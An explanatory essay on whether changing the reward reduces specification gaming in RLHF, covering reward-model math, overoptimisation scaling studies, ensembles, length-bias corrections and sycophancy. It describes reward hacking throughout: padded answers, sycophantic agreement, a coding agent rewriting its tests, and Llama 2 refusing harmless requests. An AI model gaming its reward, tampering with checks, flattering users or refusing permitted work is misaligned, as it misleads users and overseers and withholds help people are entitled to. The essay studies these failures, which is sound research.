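# Does changing the reward reduce specification gaming in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

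## How human feedback becomes a reward, and how models game it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which nobody can write down as a formula but a reader can recognise when comparing two answers. It is one stage of post-training, the process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. RLHF is open to gaming because it trains the language model to raise a score that a second model computes as a stand-in for human judgement. The language model can raise that score in ways that the people who gave the judgements would not endorse.

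### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Next they show people two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally they train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

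Comparisons suit this purpose because many requests have no correct answer. Lambert, for example, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers could say which of the two poems they like better.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers add a small output layer that produces a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, in place of a next word. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which every item has a hidden strength and the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength:

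$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one answer scores 1 point more than the other, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so it predicts that about 73% of people will prefer that answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to this sum if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

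This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A more troublesome ambiguity, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*, is that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not settle which is right. If the answers people preferred were nearly always both more thorough and longer, the data cannot show whether people preferred them for their thoroughness or their length, and a reward model may well learn to reward both.

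### From the score to a policy

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy $\pi$ is the probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training runs in a loop: the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds this maximises

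$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

on average over the prompts in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The first term is the expected proxy reward. "Proxy" marks the difference between $\tilde R$, the score that training maximises, and the true reward $R$, which is what the designers actually want and which nobody observes in full. The second term is a leash. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and it grows large when the policy often produces answers that the reference policy would hardly ever give. The constant $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. When the leash is too loose, Lambert reports, models can drift into repeated text, sudden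 changes of language or plain nonsense.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, so both terms fit under one average, $\mathbb{E}[\tilde R - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. Maximising this is the same as minimising $\mathbb{E}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tilde R/\beta]$. Apart from a constant that does not involve $\pi$, that expression is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and the distribution

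$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In words, the ideal policy takes the old probability of each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of the score.

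Small faults in a reward model matter so much because of that exponential. Suppose two answers have the same content and are equally likely under the reference policy, but one is padded and the reward model gives it an extra point for the padding. That point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the padded answer. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the padded answer about 2.7 times as often as the plain one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training runs move towards the optimal policy without reaching it.

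The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

Developers can use preferences to train a model in several ways. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit reward.

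Best-of-n does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With $n = 1$ the score has no influence, and a larger $n$ optimises the proxy harder. This makes best-of-n convenient for experiments, because researchers can control the optimisation pressure by changing $n$. But Lambert notes that online reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further from its reference than best-of-n does, so a reward that holds up under best-of-n may still fail in training.

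### What counts as gaming

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

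DeepMind (2020) used the same CoastRunners boat to explain a hazard of shaping rewards, which reward steps on the way to a goal. They make learning easier, but they can change which policy is optimal. As a result, the boat's optimal policy was to go in circles.

OpenAI proposed human feedback as one remedy for the boat, suggesting that a very small amount of evaluation by a person might have stopped the circling. That seems right, since anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. OpenAI also warned about another remedy, inferring a reward function from many similar games. If a neural network did the inferring, the resulting function might have regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. The same worry applies to a reward model for chat, which is a neural network extrapolating from a limited set of comparisons.

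Padding is the plainest example in language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite the link between length and reward as a recurring fault of learned reward models that leads to wordy policies. A policy trained on such a reward may restate the question, add unnecessary caveats and repeat itself at the end, which raises its score without helping the reader. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that the proxy rewards it even though it adds nothing to true reward once the other properties of the answer are fixed. Lambert also describes answers that sound confident but are no more helpful, and policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) because some accident of reward-model training made those tokens score well.

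A lot of bad behaviour is not gaming. If a model gives the wrong date for a treaty because it never learned the right one, it has made an ordinary error, which does not raise its reward. If it states the wrong date confidently because confident answers score higher, only the confidence is gaming. Sometimes the behaviour is more or less what the designers asked for. Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023, became known for refusing harmless requests, such as how to "kill" (stop) a process on a Linux computer. Lambert lists excessive refusal among the common signs of over-optimisation, but he thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method for these cases, and points to the developers' data guidelines and the instructions the models were given when they ran.

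Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Gaming can start well before that. For example, a policy may pad its answers from early on while the answers are still improving overall. Overoptimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns a higher proxy reward on new prompts too, and Lambert attributes the problem to the proxy reward itself.

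Tampering is interference with the process that produces the score. A coding agent tampers if it rewrites the tests that its program must pass, whereas the boat earned its points under the rules of the game. Some researchers count tampering as a kind of reward hacking, but the remedies differ. Protecting the test files stops an agent from rewriting them, but protecting a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores does not stop a policy from writing long answers. In ordinary RLHF for chat, the policy only produces text and has no access to the reward model's parameters.

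### Ways of changing the reward

Developers who notice gaming commonly edit the reward and train again. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this cycle is unavoidable wherever no automatic check can settle whether an answer is good, because nobody can specify a learned reward correctly in one attempt. The edits take several forms:

- Developers can correct one feature. They might subtract a fixed amount from the score for every hundred tokens of an answer, or estimate how strongly the reward model's scores depend on length and take that part out.
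- They can improve the reward model with better or more varied comparisons, or combine several reward models into an ensemble, in the hope that an answer which fools one will not fool the rest.
- They can change the feedback itself: who gives it, what the raters see, and whether signals from ordinary users count, such as ratings, requests for a new answer or an angry reply.
- They can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grading model checks one by one.
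- For mathematics and code they can replace the learned score with an automatic test, which compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the program.
- They can build a detector for a known form of gaming and deduct reward whenever it fires.

Changing $\beta$ or stopping training early alters how strongly training optimizes the score but leaves the score itself unchanged, so neither belongs on this list.

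DeepMind's point about shaping rewards also applies to these edits. When an episode ends after a single answer, an added reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out in $Z(x)$ and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A length penalty depends on the answer, so it moves the optimum, as the developers intend. But it shifts the whole distribution of answers, including every property that tends to accompany length, and the exponential still gives the most weight to whatever scores highest under the new reward.

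An edit to the reward can have several outcomes. Gaming may decline, in which case answers lose their padding, true reward rises and no other spurious feature takes over. Gaming may instead relocate, as when a policy that can no longer raise its score with long answers raises it with confident-sounding ones. Lamparth and colleagues call relocation without any improvement in true reward "reward bias substitution". Or the edit may simply lower quality. Some answers are long because the question needs a long answer, so a penalty that removes padding can also remove substance. The outcomes can also be mixed. True reward can rise overall while a new bias appears, and a developer who looks only at the overall gain will miss the bias.

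Researchers disagree about whether changing the reward reduces gaming. Some argue that policies exploit errors in the reward, so a more accurate reward leaves less to exploit. Others argue that spurious features are correlated with one another, so correcting one flaw tends to push the policy towards another. A third view is that optimising any imperfect proxy strongly enough will produce gaming, so the choice of metric matters less than knowing when to stop training.

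## The case that better reward signals reduce gaming

Researchers who favour better reward signals attribute gaming to errors in the proxy reward. A policy can raise its score without helping anyone only where the proxy scores an answer higher than it deserves. On this view, larger reward models, more comparisons, ensembles, corrections for particular biases and rubric graders are all meant to leave the policy fewer errors to exploit. Experiments can test this view. If it is correct, true reward should climb higher and start to fall later when developers improve the reward model and optimise against it just as hard.

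### How an error does harm

The simplest kind of error is random noise. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus noise $Z$ that has nothing to do with the answer's quality, so that $\tilde R = R + Z$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what a high score is then worth. If both parts follow a normal distribution, an answer with score $s$ has an expected true reward of

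$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \tilde R = s] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in score that is real. When noise and true reward have equal variance, the share is one half, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Halving the variance of the noise raises the share to two thirds. With a less noisy reward model, the same gain in score therefore reflects a larger gain in true reward.

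However, noise of this kind only makes the improvement in true reward smaller than the increase in scores, and never makes true reward fall. Gao and colleagues did see true reward fall in their experiments, and they attribute this mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards lengths where this stops being true, and the link between score and quality weakens. A better reward model should help here too, because it extrapolates more sensibly.

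### Larger reward models and more comparisons

To measure such a fall, Gao and colleagues needed a true reward they could observe. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and set aside a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimised a policy from OpenAI's GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

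They measured that movement as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone: it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, in units called nats. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ describes how strongly it bends back down. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

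Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. To illustrate the effect of a better reward model with invented coefficients, suppose two models both have $\alpha = 1$, but $\beta$ is 0.25 for the weaker model and 0.2 for the better one.

| Distance $d$ | Answers drawn, $n$ | Gold reward, weaker model | Gold reward, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
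| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 0.94 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The better reward model raises the peak gold reward by a quarter and delays overoptimisation, so a developer can draw almost ten times as many answers before the gold reward starts to fall. But the reward still falls eventually, and at $d = 5$ the whole gain is gone.

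Changing only $\beta$ is a simplification for best-of-n, where both fitted coefficients shifted with the size of the reward model. It fits reinforcement learning better, where Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across all sizes while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The reinforcement-learning curve has its peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so its position is very sensitive to $\beta$. With the coefficients in the table, the better reward model would move the peak outward by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.25 for best-of-n.

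More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance, but beyond that point they all improved with more data, and the gold reward after optimisation rose too. The extra comparisons had to be new. Four passes over the same data left the gold reward unchanged, whereas a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If this were true in general, developers could use an ordinary accuracy test to judge how far to trust a reward.

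Gao and colleagues also found that a policy of 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one of 1.2 billion. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. This supports the position because it suggests that the reward model sets the limit more than the strength of the policy does. However, two policy sizes are limited evidence. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and that their formulas may break down for models that can.

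Developers can also keep improving the reward model during training, by collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retraining on them. The reinforcement-learning formula gives an estimate of the benefit. Split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new reward model for each round. Every round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the $k$ rounds together give

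$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the benefit of each extra round shrinks. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added.

All these results measure errors against a gold reward that is itself a model. If human raters prefer answers that only look right, a proxy that copied their labels perfectly would copy that error too. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their experiments support the claim that a proxy is harder to game when it matches the labels more closely, but they cannot show whether the labels are accurate.

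### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 experiments left one practical matter open, because the coefficients did not follow a clean pattern as the amount of data changed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely move the policy given the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Their answer starts from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a new prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$. For a policy that has learned from $M$ comparisons and may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, they prove that the average gain in true reward $\Delta$ obeys

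$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Both limits in the formula follow from the fact that the best of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. The first limit arises because a budget of $K$ nats lets a policy do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any of the others, so however well a developer fits the reward model, the policy can only choose well among the answers that the comparisons cover.

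The safe budget is therefore about $\log(pM)$ nats. A larger budget risks optimising for errors, while a smaller one leaves information unused. Because the budget is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons increase it by only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the peak gold reward that best-of-n reached across values of $n$. They also reweighted the answers by the exponential of the proxy score, which approximates the optimal policy of KL-regularised training. The peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in best-of-n peaks, while a straight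 line in $M$ accounted for 57.1%.

A plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and the tests could not distinguish the two curves for that proxy. For the larger proxies, the tests favoured the square root of the logarithm. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to around 95 or 96%, and the plain logarithm fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. So the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. If gains were strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only 40%.

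More data raised the best achievable reward, both in theory and in every setting the researchers tried, which supports the case for better reward signals. But a developer who wants to optimise much harder needs exponentially more comparisons. The experiments used neither human labels nor an actual training run, so any estimate of how much optimisation is safe in RLHF remains an extrapolation.

### Combining several reward models

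Larger reward models usually require larger pretrained models, which are expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried a cheaper improvement, training five reward models instead of one and treating differences among their scores as a sign that the reward might be unreliable.

The obvious way to combine the scores is to average them, but one badly mistaken model can still pull up the average. Coste and colleagues therefore compared averaging with two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest of the scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

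$$\tilde R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the score from model $i$, $\bar R$ is the average over the $k$ models, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests, the rules behave as follows on three invented answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
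|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and helpful | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| The plain answer, padded | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

Averaging the five models' scores ranks the nonsense above the plain answer, while both cautious rules rank the nonsense lower. None of the three rules ranks the padding below the plain answer, because all five models overrate it.

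Coste and colleagues followed the 2022 design with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had up to 1.3 billion and their gold reward model had 7 billion. Because human raters often disagree, they also ran versions in which they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation under either cautious rule, but averaging did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was higher than with a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

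Reinforcement learning was a harder test, where the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger to stop overoptimisation, which considerably reduced performance. The ensemble's gains added to those from larger reward models and more data, so developers can combine all three.

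Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) are more reserved in *Helping or Herding?*, whose subtitle states that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The design used by Coste and colleagues shows one reason. Their five models shared the same pretrained starting point and training data, and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Chance differences in training can make such models disagree, but if the comparisons themselves favour long answers, all five are likely to learn that preference, and the variance penalty will not detect it. Randomly flipped labels are therefore a much easier test for an ensemble than a systematic preference among the raters would be, because random errors contain no consistent pattern for the models to learn.

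### Length as a worked case

When a whole ensemble shares a bias, developers can try to remove it directly. They have done this most visibly with length, which is easy to measure. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained their reward models on a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a reward that only counted tokens would have agreed with them that often.

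An ordinary reward model learns part of this shortcut. The one that Zhao and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, picked the preferred answer in 81% of pairs when that answer was longer, but in only 57% when it was shorter. For Google's Gemma2-9B, accuracy when the preferred answer was shorter was 48%, slightly worse than chance.

Researchers have tried several ways to correct for length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, penalized answers in proportion to their length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built ODIN, a reward model with two output heads, one for length and one for quality. Training removes the linear correlation between the quality score and length, so the score no longer rises as answers get longer.

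Both methods assume that the bias grows linearly with length, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it does not. If a reward model adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens corrects a 100-token answer exactly. But the same penalty subtracts 3 points from a 300-token answer that had gained only 1, so the corrected reward penalizes long answers.

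Their alternative, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the bias in three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up the length bias.
2. They train a small second network that sees only the length of each answer. It learns to produce an output that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score, and so traces how much of the score length alone can predict.
3. They train the reward model further on the human comparisons, adding a penalty for any correlation between its score and the small network's output. Every eight steps they switch between training the reward model and updating the small network, so that the network keeps up with whatever bias remains.

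The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods by using each reward model to choose the best of eight answers. A GPT-4 judge then compared the chosen answers with those of the starting model, and a statistical adjustment removed the judge's own preference for length. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

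| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Length-adjusted win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

FiMi-RM also had the highest length-adjusted win rate with Gemma2-9B. It did so again when the researchers relabeled 8,000 preference pairs with each reward model and trained a policy on them with DPO. In the Qwen version of that test, the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174, while the win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The simple length penalty also shortened answers, but its win rate was slightly lower than the ordinary reward model's.

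Answers became shorter and were judged better, as the position predicts. The reward model's overall accuracy on the human comparisons fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues reply that favoring length inflates an ordinary reward model's accuracy, since the longer answer wins in most pairs. That is plausible, but it means accuracy on human comparisons can be a poor guide to whether a reward has improved. They also concede that people may want longer answers to some requests. Their main tests measured quality and length but no other bias, and they did not run online reinforcement learning, which typically changes a policy more.

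### Which biases a simple correction can remove

Length might be an unusually easy bias to repair. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined a wider set of biases in five open reward models. Four were close to the state of the art, and the fifth was an older one based on a small language model called DeBERTa. Fein and Lamparth, who also co-wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*, do not assume that every bias can be repaired.

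Their correction works inside the reward model. Before computing a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers take answers that show a trait and matched answers that do not, average $\mathbf{h}$ over each group, and subtract one average from the other. After rescaling to length one, the difference is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for the trait. They then delete whatever part of $\mathbf{h}$ lies along that direction:

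$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The output layer computes the score from what is left. The method needs only a modest set of example answers and no retraining. It works well if the reward model represents the trait along a single direction that encodes little else.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, where padding does not change whether an answer is right. They measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, first when the correct answer was concise and then when it was padded to nearly three times the length. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct answer 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% of the time when it was padded. The increase came from length, and after the correction both figures were close to 46%.

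Several of the newer models were instead biased against long answers. The reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose the correct answer 81% of the time when that answer was concise but only 56% when it was padded. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The linear correction raised the model's accuracy to 76% when the correct answer was padded and barely changed it when the correct answer was concise. Another newer model, Skywork-Llama-8B, improved by only two points, which was not statistically significant.

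The correction also reduced the models' bias against hedging. All five reward models penalised answers that began by admitting uncertainty. When the researchers put such an opening before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 23 percentage points. After the correction, the loss was under 2 points for every model, and the DeBERTa model slightly favoured hedged answers. The five models came from three developers and all had this fault, which suggests that a more varied ensemble would not necessarily have caught it.

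The correction was only partly successful against position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list. In the DeBERTa model, it cut the spread in accuracy across the four positions from 28 points to 4 on mathematics questions, but in Skywork-Llama-8B it had almost no effect in the multiple-choice test.

These repairs reduce general accuracy only slightly. With the length, position and uncertainty corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also used the length-corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four changed by 0.2 points or less. On open-ended prompts, the length-adjusted comparison favoured the corrected version of four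 models but went clearly against the corrected Allen Institute model. So the correction is most useful where a bias is large, and can do harm where the bias is small or runs in the opposite direction.

The method did not work well on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement often lowered this rate, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. On one set of varied reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%, while its rate of accepting correct ones, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 57% to 17%. The Allen Institute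 model did even worse on mathematics, where its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89% and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96% to 28%.

Deleting the direction for agreement can also remove usefulness if the measured direction mixes the two. Suppose a reward model represents each answer by two numbers, usefulness and agreement, and computes the score as usefulness plus half of agreement. If the measured direction is exactly $(0, 1)$, deleting it leaves usefulness unchanged. If it is instead $(0.6, 0.8)$, an answer with usefulness 1 and agreement 0 becomes $(0.64, -0.48)$, and its score drops from 1 to 0.4.

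Fein and colleagues checked for this kind of mixing by training a linear classifier on the models' internal numbers. For length, the classifier separated verbose from concise answers almost perfectly in the four newer models, and in most of them deleting one direction removed most of that ability. For sycophancy, even before any direction was deleted, the classifier scored only between 0.49 and 0.77 at telling agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so there is no separate direction for bad agreement that a developer could delete.

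A defender of better reward signals can answer that this is a limit of simple repairs, and that better training might still teach a reward model to separate the two. The newer models favor wrong suggestions less often than the DeBERTa model, but their general accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much less. The Allen Institute model scores 80% on RewardBench 2 and the DeBERTa model scores 26%, but they favored the mistaken user 58% and 63% of the time, respectively.

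## The case that correcting one flaw moves the gaming elsewhere

A length penalty changes what a policy earns for length. If the reward model also gives extra points for confident wording or for agreeing with the user, the policy can still earn those points after the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues build an argument on this observation, with three premises:

1. A learned reward gives points for several spurious features at once.
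2. In the answers that a model tends to write, these features are correlated with one another and with quality.
3. A correction aimed at one feature leaves the reward for the others in place.

They conclude that training on the corrected reward can push the policy along the features that remain. There is good support for the claim that reward models have several faults at once, since Fein and colleagues found biases about length, hedging and agreement side by side in the same models. The claim that a correction leaves the other rewards in place is exact for the standard linear method. That method starts by splitting the proxy reward into parts:

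$$\tilde R = g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots + g_K\phi_K + \tilde R_\perp$$

Here $\phi_k$ measures feature $k$, such as the number of tokens, $g_k$ is the number of points that go with each unit of it, and $\tilde R_\perp$ is what the features don't explain. To correct for length, a developer subtracts the length term. Lamparth and colleagues show that if the developer then repeats the split on the same answers, the coefficient for length is zero and the other coefficients are unchanged.

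This argument is incomplete, because if the edit leaves the reward for confidence unchanged, the policy's confidence might well stay the same. Confidence would rise only if the pursuit of length had been holding it down, which depends on how the two are correlated. The argument therefore depends mostly on the correlations, which differ from one model to another.

Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier study of image recognition, in which Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) reported that suppressing one shortcut in an image classifier amplifies others, and called this a whac-a-mole dilemma.

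### When a proxy is safe to optimise

An older line of theory asked whether an imperfect reward can be safe to optimise at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) < J_{\tilde R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, a higher proxy reward can never mean a lower true reward, whatever route training takes.

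Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher is at least as good for the owner. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Ignoring differences in the rooms' value can also be safe or unsafe. Equal rewards for all three rooms are safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, since the robot would then choose to clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen.

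These safe cases disappear when policies can act at random, as language models do. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 3, which keeps them in the right order. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst answer 60% of the time earns 1.2 from the proxy but only 0.8 in true reward.

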